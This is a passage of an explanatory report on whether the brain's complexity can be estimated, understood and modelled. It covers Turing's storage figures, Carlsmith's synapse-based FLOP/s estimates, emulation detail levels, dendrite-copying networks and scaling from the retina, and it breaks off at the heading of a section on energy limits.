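# Can the Brain's Complexity Be Estimated, Understood and Modelled? The Arguments, and Why People Divide over Them

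## Three questions about the brain's complexity

The human brain is a network of tens of billions of cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. Since engineers built the first electronic computers, scientists and philosophers have argued about how much computing this network does, whether people could come to understand it, and whether a machine could reproduce it. The British mathematician Alan Turing made an early attempt to put a number on the brain's capacity in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test. In this test, which he called the "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. To judge what size of machine might succeed, Turing considered the size of the brain, reporting that estimates of its storage capacity varied from 10^10 to 10^15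 binary digits, or bits (each a single 0 or 1).

At the lower estimate, the brain would hold about five times as much as the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, by Turing's own figure for the encyclopaedia. At the upper estimate, it would hold half a million times as much. He named no source for either estimate. He wrote "I incline to the lower values" and added that higher thinking probably used only a very small fraction of the total, with most of the rest used for visual impressions. A page earlier he had admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

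Much of the later debate follows the same pattern. Someone offers an estimate that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten, of which Turing's range covers five), and where people settle within the range depends a good deal on what they already found plausible. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith got this impression from consulting more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Some started from simple models that had worked fairly well and wanted strong evidence that the brain needs anything more, while others started from the brain's full biophysical detail and wanted strong evidence that a model can leave any of it out.

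### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The tips of the axon meet other neurons at synapses, junctions with a thin gap between the two cells. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes over time with the activity of the two cells. Carlsmith lists many other mechanisms, including chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. People disagree about how much these matter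 to what the brain can do.

Neuroscientists usually put the number of neurons at 86 billion. The figure comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged between 50 and 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) calculated that a sample of four can support only an average for men between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count he could find covered five older women, and the same calculation gave an average of 61 to 73 billion. The neuroscientist Roberto Lent (2025), whose group had counted the neurons in the women's brains, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* but recommended using it with caution. The disagreement hardly matters for estimating the brain's computation, because the whole range from 61 to 99 billion is less than a factor of two.

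The number of synapses is less certain. Most estimates give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in all. Firing rates are less certain still. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but average rates in living brains mostly seem to lie between 0.01 and 10, and recordings may favour the busiest cells. The brain's energy supply limits the average rate, because every spike uses energy and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts (*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25). By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He assumes an average of 0.1 to 1.

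### Four meanings of "complexity"

People who call the brain complex may be thinking of how fast it computes. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A brain compute estimate gives the FLOP/s sufficient to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software; Carlsmith's more plausible figures run from 10^13 to 10^17. Such an estimate does not imply that neurons do arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the exercise to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to study is an old steel one. A planner can work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel, and so find a number that is enough, though not the smallest such number. Besides speed, a computer must be able to store the information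 it needs and move it quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Storage, which Turing wrote about, is the number of bits a system can hold. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025), and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses. If they are right, one bit per synapse would give 10^14 to 10^15 bits, the top of Turing's range. The estimates Carlsmith collects run from a quarter of a bit to about five bits per synapse. Turing's lowest figure would leave less than one bit per neuron. He therefore seems to have been mistaken in favouring the lower values for the whole brain, but his guess that a machine could play the imitation game with far less storage than the whole brain does not depend on this.

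Descriptive complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest complete description of a thing. Its precise mathematical version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that achieves a given result, however much time or memory the program uses (Scott Aaronson, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, 2011). A brain with 10^15 synapses might have an enormous descriptive complexity, or a modest one if a short set of instructions, such as the genome, determines most of what matters.

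Computational complexity theory, Aaronson's own field, uses the word in yet another way, for how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about n^2 steps, so numbers twice as long take four times as many. The fastest method Aaronson could cite for the reverse task, finding the primes that multiply to give an n-digit number, takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. No ordinary computer that anyone knows how to build could factor a number of many thousands of digits. Theorists call a problem intractable when the number of steps grows this fast, because large cases are out of reach even though a solution exists. Complexity in this sense applies only to problems, so a single brain, with its fixed number of neurons, doesn't have it, but the task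 of recovering a circuit from recordings of n neurons does.

These quantities can differ greatly for a single program. For example, a program that prints every whole number from 1 to 10^1000 and then stops can be written on one line. That line determines every digit of the output, so the output also has a tiny descriptive complexity, although the observable universe has too few atoms to print it on. The program needs little storage, because it keeps only the current number, which takes at most about 3,300 bits. But it takes 10^1000 steps. Aaronson points out that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check 2^1000 cases, and 2^1000 is a far smaller number, with only about 300 digits. Each digit added to the target multiplies the work by ten. The number of operations per second the program needs depends on the deadline, and without a deadline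 any speed is enough.

A disk that holds a trillion coin tosses is the opposite case. It has large storage and almost certainly high descriptive complexity, since no description much shorter than the tosses themselves will reproduce them. Yet the disk computes nothing. Brains do have deadlines (a person must catch a ball before it lands), so it makes sense to ask how many operations per second they perform.

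### Why one answer does not settle the others

How much the brain computes is a question of speed and storage. Whether people can understand the brain depends more on how long a description they would have to grasp and how hard it would be to find. Whether a machine could reproduce the brain depends on all of these and on data.

An estimate of the brain's complexity does not provide a model of it. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 binary digits, and the parts of machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought the difficulty lay in the programming. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much, provided they threw nothing away, so he suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and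 biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to a shortage of data on what the mapped connections do, rather than to a lack of computing power, and notes that a single graphics processor can run a model of an insect's entire nervous system.

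A working model does not bring understanding either. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and alter. They found interesting structure in the data but could not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. People can also understand a system's principles without being able to model a particular case. For example, they understand the physics of the atmosphere but cannot predict the weather a month ahead.

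Turing also gave the pessimists an example. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He wanted to counter an argument against thinking machines by showing that laws can govern a system's behaviour even when observers fail to find them. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, take the example as a warning to neuroscience. They argue that if a thousand years is too short to infer so small a program from its behaviour, a complete mathematical description of the brain must be even further off. They concede that recordings from inside the brain narrow the search, much as a look at the electrical charges inside the Manchester machine would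 have done, but think there are too many candidate equations for this to change the outlook soon. They describe the work as extremely slow but say explicitly that it is not impossible.

In this report, an optimist is someone who thinks the brain can be usefully estimated, understood or modelled, and a pessimist is someone who thinks it cannot. The labels apply to a person's view on one question at a time. Turing, for example, was an optimist about building a machine that could hold its own in conversation, but close to a pessimist about working out the rules of a mind from its behaviour.

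### Simulation and emulation, in principle and in practice

"Reproducing" the brain can mean simulating it or emulating it. Zanichelli and colleagues follow definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside the model. An emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so when asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

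Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "at a chosen level of detail", because nobody yet knows which details an emulation can leave out. A model can also count as an emulation and still predict the real brain poorly. Brain compute estimates have a looser target than emulation does. Carlsmith arrives at his figures by counting the brain's mechanisms, but he aims to match only its task performance, meaning its inputs and outputs.

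Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor physics rules it out, and possible in practice if people could do it with the resources, data and time they might actually have. Aaronson argues that philosophers should pay more attention to this difference, because almost every problem people want to solve is computable, and what matters is whether it can be computed efficiently. If one side of a debate means "in principle" and the other means "in practice", they can go on disagreeing indefinitely even though both are right.

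Neuroscientists disagree even about what is possible in principle. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists they surveyed whether someone with sufficiently sophisticated techniques could read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, down to its individual molecules. Of those who answered, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. The median predictions for emulation in practice were around 2045 for the *C. elegans* worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

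The respondents also estimated the probability that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41%, but few answers were near it. The answers clustered around two peaks, at about 10% and 75%. They did not correlate significantly with self-rated expertise in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling. Fewer than one in eight of the invited scientists replied, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, though a low response rate alone would not obviously produce two peaks. Respondents' own estimates correlated strongly with their guesses at what other neuroscientists would say (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation), which suggests that many on each side thought their own view was the common one.

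## Estimating the brain's computation by counting its parts

A simple way to estimate the brain's computation is to count its parts and multiply by how often each acts. The mathematician John von Neumann did this in a 1958 book. He supposed that a nerve cell can take in about 14 distinct signals a second, multiplied this by 10^10 cells, and got roughly 10^11 bits per second, as Carlsmith reports. Later writers mostly counted synapses, which outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. Carlsmith lists nine estimates that multiply a number of synapses by an average firing rate, and they range from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. The estimates use different synapse counts and firing rates but nearly the same method. They therefore support the method less than their number suggests, because if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong approach, all nine are wrong.

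Carlsmith calls his own version the mechanistic method. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect how well the brain performs a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that produces the same outgoing signals in response to the same incoming signals could therefore replace the cell, even if it omits nearly all of the cell's chemistry. A set of such models for all the relevant cells would perform tasks as well as the brain does. He divides the computation these models need into three parts, which cover spikes between neurons, the changes involved in learning, and any other kind of signalling.

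### Spikes arriving at synapses

The central calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each receives per second, and then by the number of floating point operations (FLOP) needed to compute the effect of one spike. In the simplest account, this takes one operation, adding the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The arithmetic does not need high precision, since most estimates put the information held in a synapse's strength at a few bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

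At the high end he allows 100 operations per spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had budgeted 40 for the way a synapse's effect on the cell develops over about 20 milliseconds, and the rest is a cushion for things that Carlsmith might have missed. The two ends then work out as follows:

Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

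The two results differ by four orders of magnitude. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for one, and the computation per spike accounts for two. Better measurements could narrow the ranges for synapse count and firing rate, but microscopes and electrodes can't directly measure the computation per spike, because it depends on which features of a synapse a model can ignore.

The firing rate also explains much of the gap between Carlsmith's estimates and earlier ones, many of which assumed about 100 spikes per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached 10^17 operations per second in 1998 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 10^15. Carlsmith strongly doubts that the average is 100. He thinks 10 is possible but unlikely, and that rate would raise the high end of his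 range to 10^18.

The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even at one operation per update, the lowest total would be at the top of Carlsmith's range.

### Firing, learning and other signals

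The estimate must also include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model neuron's voltage may have to be compared with the firing threshold every millisecond, while a synapse receives a spike less than once a second on average. This difference in frequency offsets most of the difference in number, so the computation for firing can be a significant part of the total.

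Carlsmith compares several models of how a neuron responds to its inputs. The one that needs the least computation is the rule used in many artificial neural networks, in which a unit outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. At one operation every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons would need 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. It reproduces behaviors of real neurons that the simplest spiking models miss, such as firing more slowly as a steady input continues. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. The range is the same as for synapses, but here all of the spread comes from the choice of model.

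Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley models of every neuron would be more than the task requires. Some evidence comes from a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the rhythm of stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Hodgkin-Huxley models that treat each cell as a single point, with no branches, reproduce the rhythms well. Simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties also produced nearly the same behaviour, which suggests a model need not get each value exactly right. However, Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told him that its biological details help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do.

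Carlsmith found no agreed account of how the brain learns, so he looked at how much computation several candidates would need. Under Hebbian rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two cells it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train most artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories do not wipe out old ones, and might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. If the baseline is one operation per spike, all of these fit within the 100 he had allowed. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. There are far more channels than synapses, so on this view learning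 would take more computation. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

He accepts that some of the brain's other signals are important but gives them no separate budget. Neuromodulators, for example, are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Many spread slowly through the tissue, and by one estimate a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of one of them. A signal that is slow, rare and the same for many cells should need few operations to model. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if a glial cell took as many operations to model as a neuron, the total would less than double, a small change in a range of four orders of magnitude. This holds even if glia compute, as they seem to in zebrafish, where activity in one type builds up while the animal's actions have no effect and then changes its behaviour.

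Electrical synapses, which join two cells directly, are harder to dismiss. A model may have to update them every millisecond instead of once per spike. They would then need to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to add little to the total computation, and Carlsmith does not know whether they are. He relies on his impression that most computational neuroscientists treat all these signals as secondary, but he admits the impression may reflect old assumptions and the limits of experiments.

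### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software, which he warns could be very difficult to write. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. For comparison, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s. His probabilities are personal degrees of confidence based on four methods, of which he gives the mechanistic one the most weight.

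A single model that performed the tasks with a given amount of computation would show that the amount is enough, but showing that it is required would mean ruling out every way of performing them with less, including ways nobody has thought of. A successful brain model that ran on 10^17 FLOP/s would leave open whether another could run on 10^13. Nobody has built such a model with any amount of computation, so Carlsmith's claim that 10^15 is enough is itself a judgement about which simplifications would work.

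His method can greatly overestimate the computation when the person counting does not know what the parts are for. Carlsmith gives the example of a graphics chip with 2×10^10 transistors that switch about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2×10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14. The count is 200,000 times too high because it takes many transistors to do one arithmetic operation. Neurons may be similar, since the brain often seems to use large groups of noisy cells to represent a single quantity. Evolution also had to work within limits on the brain's volume and energy use and could not redesign the system from scratch, as Carlsmith (2020) notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer work. But a count can also be too low if models at the chosen level of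 detail cannot do what the brain does.

His training is in philosophy, and he writes that little if any of the evidence is "particularly conclusive". The ranges for synapses, firing and learning look alike partly because he did not estimate them independently. He began with one operation per spike and then noticed that one or two extra orders of magnitude would cover most of the complications. He also did not try to interview a representative sample of experts. He consulted people who had relevant expertise and were willing to talk, some of them recommended by others on the list, and he suspects that this favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Neuroscientists who think the question premature would presumably have been less inclined to discuss it. Several participants were still open to much higher numbers. Eric Jonas, for example, told him that computation in the dendrites could conceivably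 add one to five orders of magnitude to a simple model of a neuron.

### How much detail a model needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, has a table showing how the estimate changes as a model includes more detail. The report is about emulation, a stricter goal than Carlsmith's. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of quantities a model must track by the updates per second and the operations per update.

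| Level of detail | Things to keep track of | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each small piece of a cell | 10^16 variables | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Amounts of the chemicals in each piece | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Amounts of proteins as well | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
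| States of groups of proteins | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Positions of those groups | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The estimate rises by 28 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last. Twelve of these come from the number of things tracked, thirteen from the number of updates per second, and only three from the number of operations per update. The choice of time step is therefore as important as the choice of parts. The entries are also rough. Carlsmith points out that ten operations per update in the second row would give 10^19, not the printed 10^18.

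Time steps also explain why the figure for spiking neurons lies above Carlsmith's whole range, although he too is modelling neurons that spike. Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection a thousand times a second, whereas he counts a connection only when a spike arrives. Elsewhere in the same work they give a formula that fits his approach better. The cost of simulating one second of brain activity is

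c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The constant c_U is the cost of updating one neuron, and c_P the cost of delivering one spike to one synapse. With 10^11 neurons, steps of one millisecond, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, there are 10^14 neuron updates and 10^15 deliveries. If an update takes 13 operations, as in Izhikevich's model, and a delivery takes one, the total is about 2×10^15 FLOP/s. Two ways of accounting for the same kind of model can thus differ by a factor of several hundred.

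Nobody knows which row of the table describes a model that would work. The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that the necessary detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemicals in each piece of a cell, a range of seven orders of magnitude, from 10^18 to 10^25. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. Even so, some attendees thought the exercise had missed the main difficulty. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene said that the report did not amount to a roadmap. He said it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address how to work out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. He regarded that problem as fundamental to any question about levels of detail. Until someone solves it for real neurons, the table shows how much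 computation each level would need, but not which level a working model requires.

### The cost of copying one neuron

The low estimates assume that calculating a neuron's response to its inputs takes little computation. But dendrites do more than pass signals to the cell body. Many synapses contain NMDA receptors, proteins whose channels open fully only if the chemical signal arrives when the local voltage is already raised. Several inputs that arrive together on the same branch can therefore have a much larger effect than they would separately.

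Dario Amodei, who was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to think that such effects add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and no branches, a model of it makes 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 more operations to turn the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the result before passing it to the cell body, the model takes 1,120 operations and can do more interesting things. Since dendrites branch like a tree, there cannot be more of these transformations than there are inputs, so the number of operations can rise at most about elevenfold.

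The argument works for a model that processes every input at every time step. It is weaker for Carlsmith's calculation, which counts operations only for spikes. If each synapse receives one spike per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one operation in the simplest model. If each of 100 branches needed its own calculation every millisecond, the number of operations could rise a hundredfold or more.

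In a paper published in 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues measured how large an artificial network must be to behave like a neuron. They fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict, from the same inputs, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired in each millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels did this well. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it ranked the one with the spike higher 99% of the time, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) puts the depth needed at five to eight hidden layers (layers between the input and the output). When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the voltage-dependent effect of NMDA receptors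 from the model cell, one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs, and Beniaguev told him that the figure looked about right. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take 3.4 million between them. The total is about 10 million pairs of operations per millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range and above the level that he thought had less than a 10% chance of being required.

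Carlsmith called the result interesting evidence for high figures but did not treat it as strong evidence on its own. As Beniaguev and colleagues said, a network that copies a neuron gives only an upper limit on the computation needed to copy it, since a smaller network may do as well. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Beniaguev's networks performed almost as well with four layers as with seven. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), researchers used a model with only a few thousand to match the spikes of a detailed model of the same type of cell, also millisecond by millisecond. Their model has components designed to resemble those of a real neuron, whereas Beniaguev's network had a general-purpose structure and had to learn everything. Much of the larger network's size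 therefore seems to come from that structure rather than from the complexity of the cell.

If a model with 5,000 parameters uses each of them once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, it needs 10^7 FLOP/s. The whole brain would then need 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times less than with the seven-layer network but still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that most of the original network's computation was unnecessary and that dendrites may still need more computation than Carlsmith allowed.

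The computation needed also depends on how exact the copy has to be. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that a network with two layers, one standing for the dendrites and one for the cell body, explained 94% of the variation in a detailed model neuron's output, against 82% for a single layer. But as *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains, the earlier studies predicted a neuron's average firing rate over time, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues predicted individual spikes. Neuroscientists still disagree about when the timing of single spikes matters. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many settings but not all. Finer timing makes the copy larger still. *Parallel functional architectures* describes a network trained at a resolution of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1, and mainly for this reason it had 31 million parameters, despite having only four layers.

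Other considerations point to higher figures. The cell being copied was itself a computer model, and a real cell may do more. Human neurons also seem harder to copy than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of equal size copied model rat cells more accurately than model human cells at every depth tested. The human cells have larger and more elaborate dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. It is less clear whether a neuron that is hard to predict does a correspondingly large amount of useful computing. Carlsmith remarks that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a real pyramidal cell a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten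 digits. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a single neuron could manage it.

### Simple behaviour from complicated cells

All of these experiments used simulated neurons, and recordings from living animals give a different impression. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Christopher Lynn (2025) asked how much of a neuron's activity can be predicted if each input contributes separately, with no added effect from combinations. This model is equivalent to a standard artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability of firing. It can represent a cell that fires when either of two inputs is active, but it can learn nothing about a cell that fires when exactly one is active, because neither input alone helps predict the output.

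In a recording of 1,485 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, such models explained over 90% of a typical neuron's variability with 214 inputs. In the visual cortex they explained 91% with 108. In the worm *C. elegans*, where it is possible to record from nearly the whole brain, they explained 62% with five. The models also predicted 99.85% of the three-way correlations in the hippocampus, though they were not fitted to them. Lynn concludes that most neurons fit simple artificial models despite their intricate biology. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI* reaches the opposite conclusion based on the work on dendrites, calling the same artificial neurons "dramatic oversimplifications".

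Both can be right, because they describe neurons at different scales. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose length depends on the ruler. The article's example is an imaginary cell with two branches of three inputs each. The cell has a 6% chance of firing, which rises to 46% when all three inputs on one branch are active and to 86% when all six are. A model that considers each input separately, ignoring combinations, captures 55% of the information that the inputs carry about the output. A model of the same kind captures 81% when each branch is treated as one unit, and 99% at the cell body. The coarser descriptions of the same cell look simpler because they leave out most of its complexity.

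Lynn's figures do not have quite this problem, because they are shares of a neuron's total variability, not of the information that survives in the coarse description. A high share of the total means that little is left to explain. But the inputs to his models are other recorded neurons whose activity helps with the prediction, and they need not be connected to the cell. If something else drives several neurons together, his model can predict one from the others without reproducing how any of them works. His predictions for the hippocampus also use 30-millisecond windows, thirty times coarser than the target that Beniaguev and colleagues set.

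This may not be a weakness for an estimate of the brain's compute. If each neuron's activity is largely predictable from that of a few hundred others, the network contains a lot of repetition, and a model might represent groups of cells instead of individual ones. Carlsmith cites a finding that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. He thought averaging over groups might lower the estimate a great deal, and would have investigated this next if he had had more time. But a model that predicts recorded activity may fail when an experimenter changes something below its level of detail, for example by blocking the NMDA receptors on a single branch. Dehghani therefore holds that the right resolution depends on what a researcher wants to observe and intends to disturb. An emulation that has to predict the effects of a drug on those receptors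 would need to include the branches, even if a model that only has to perform the brain's tasks could omit them.

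## Checking the estimate from outside

Counting synapses gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain's computation, provided the researcher has correctly judged which features of neurons a model can ignore. Other methods try to avoid this judgement by starting from a machine that already does part of the brain's work, from the physical limits on anything that runs on 20 watts, or from the amount of information neurons send one another. Carlsmith tried all three in his 2020 study.

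### Scaling up from a part that machines can match

The functional method takes a piece of the nervous system whose job a machine can do, works out how much computation the machine uses, and multiplies by how much larger the whole brain is than the piece. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it in 1988 to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Carlsmith recounts, Moravec treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in one patch of an image took about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, so he gave each fibre one patch. He allowed ten detections a second, which is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images as separate:

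10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the multiplier depends on what one compares. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The ratio of their weights is also uncertain, because published figures for the retina's weight differ by a factor of 20. Depending on the multiplier, the estimate ranges from 10^12 to 10^15. Moravec preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg thought differences in tissue structure made volume a poor guide, and preferred to count neurons.

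The calculation covers only edge and motion detection, but neuroscientists have found that the retina does much more. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't appear, adapt to different light levels, and suppress vision while the eye jumps. By 2020 researchers had also trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells, the cells whose axons form the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks used 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling these figures up to a million cells and then to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

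These higher figures are uncertain, partly because they depend on how many cells the total is divided by. One of the networks needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, and very little more to predict 2,500 cells, because it uses most of the same computation for all of them. Carlsmith divided the total by 2,500. Dividing by the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment would have given a result about 200 times higher. The networks must also reproduce each cell's spikes, which is a stricter task than that of Moravec's machine. Carlsmith noticed that image-recognition networks, which take in larger pictures and do a great deal that the retina does not, also run on about 10^10 FLOP/s. He took this as a hint that the retina networks are bigger than the retina's job requires, and treated their figures as only weak evidence that the counting range is too low.

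The method also works only if the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The retina specialises in one set of tasks, has fewer connections per cell than the cortex, sends signals mostly in one direction, and probably changes less with experience. Moravec answered this kind of objection by arguing that vision matters so much to survival that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. If so, his estimate is too high rather than too low. Nobody has measured computation per gram in either tissue, so people's conclusions depend on which difference they think matters more.

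Carlsmith made another estimate by comparing the visual cortex, the region of the brain's outer layer that handles sight, with EfficientNet-B2, a network that names the main object in a photograph. The network was about as accurate as people on a standard test with 1,000 categories, and it used 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. The comparison has some basis, because networks trained only to classify pictures were among the best predictors of activity in monkeys' visual cortex. However, they explained only about half of the variation that the pictures could account for.

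He then had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into naming objects, and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully, since networks of that time coped less well with unfamiliar kinds of photograph. For a middle estimate he chose 1% of the capacity and a network 100 times larger. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the larger network would correspond to between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

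10^10 FLOP/s × 100 = 10^12 FLOP/s

10^12 FLOP/s ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses took the result as low as 10^13 and as high as 3×10^17. Carlsmith's largest multiplier was 1,000, and he wrote that he had "basically just pulled this number out of thin air". He also doubted that the share of capacity has a true value, and compared estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does not specialise neatly. In mice, the neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements.

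### The limit set by energy

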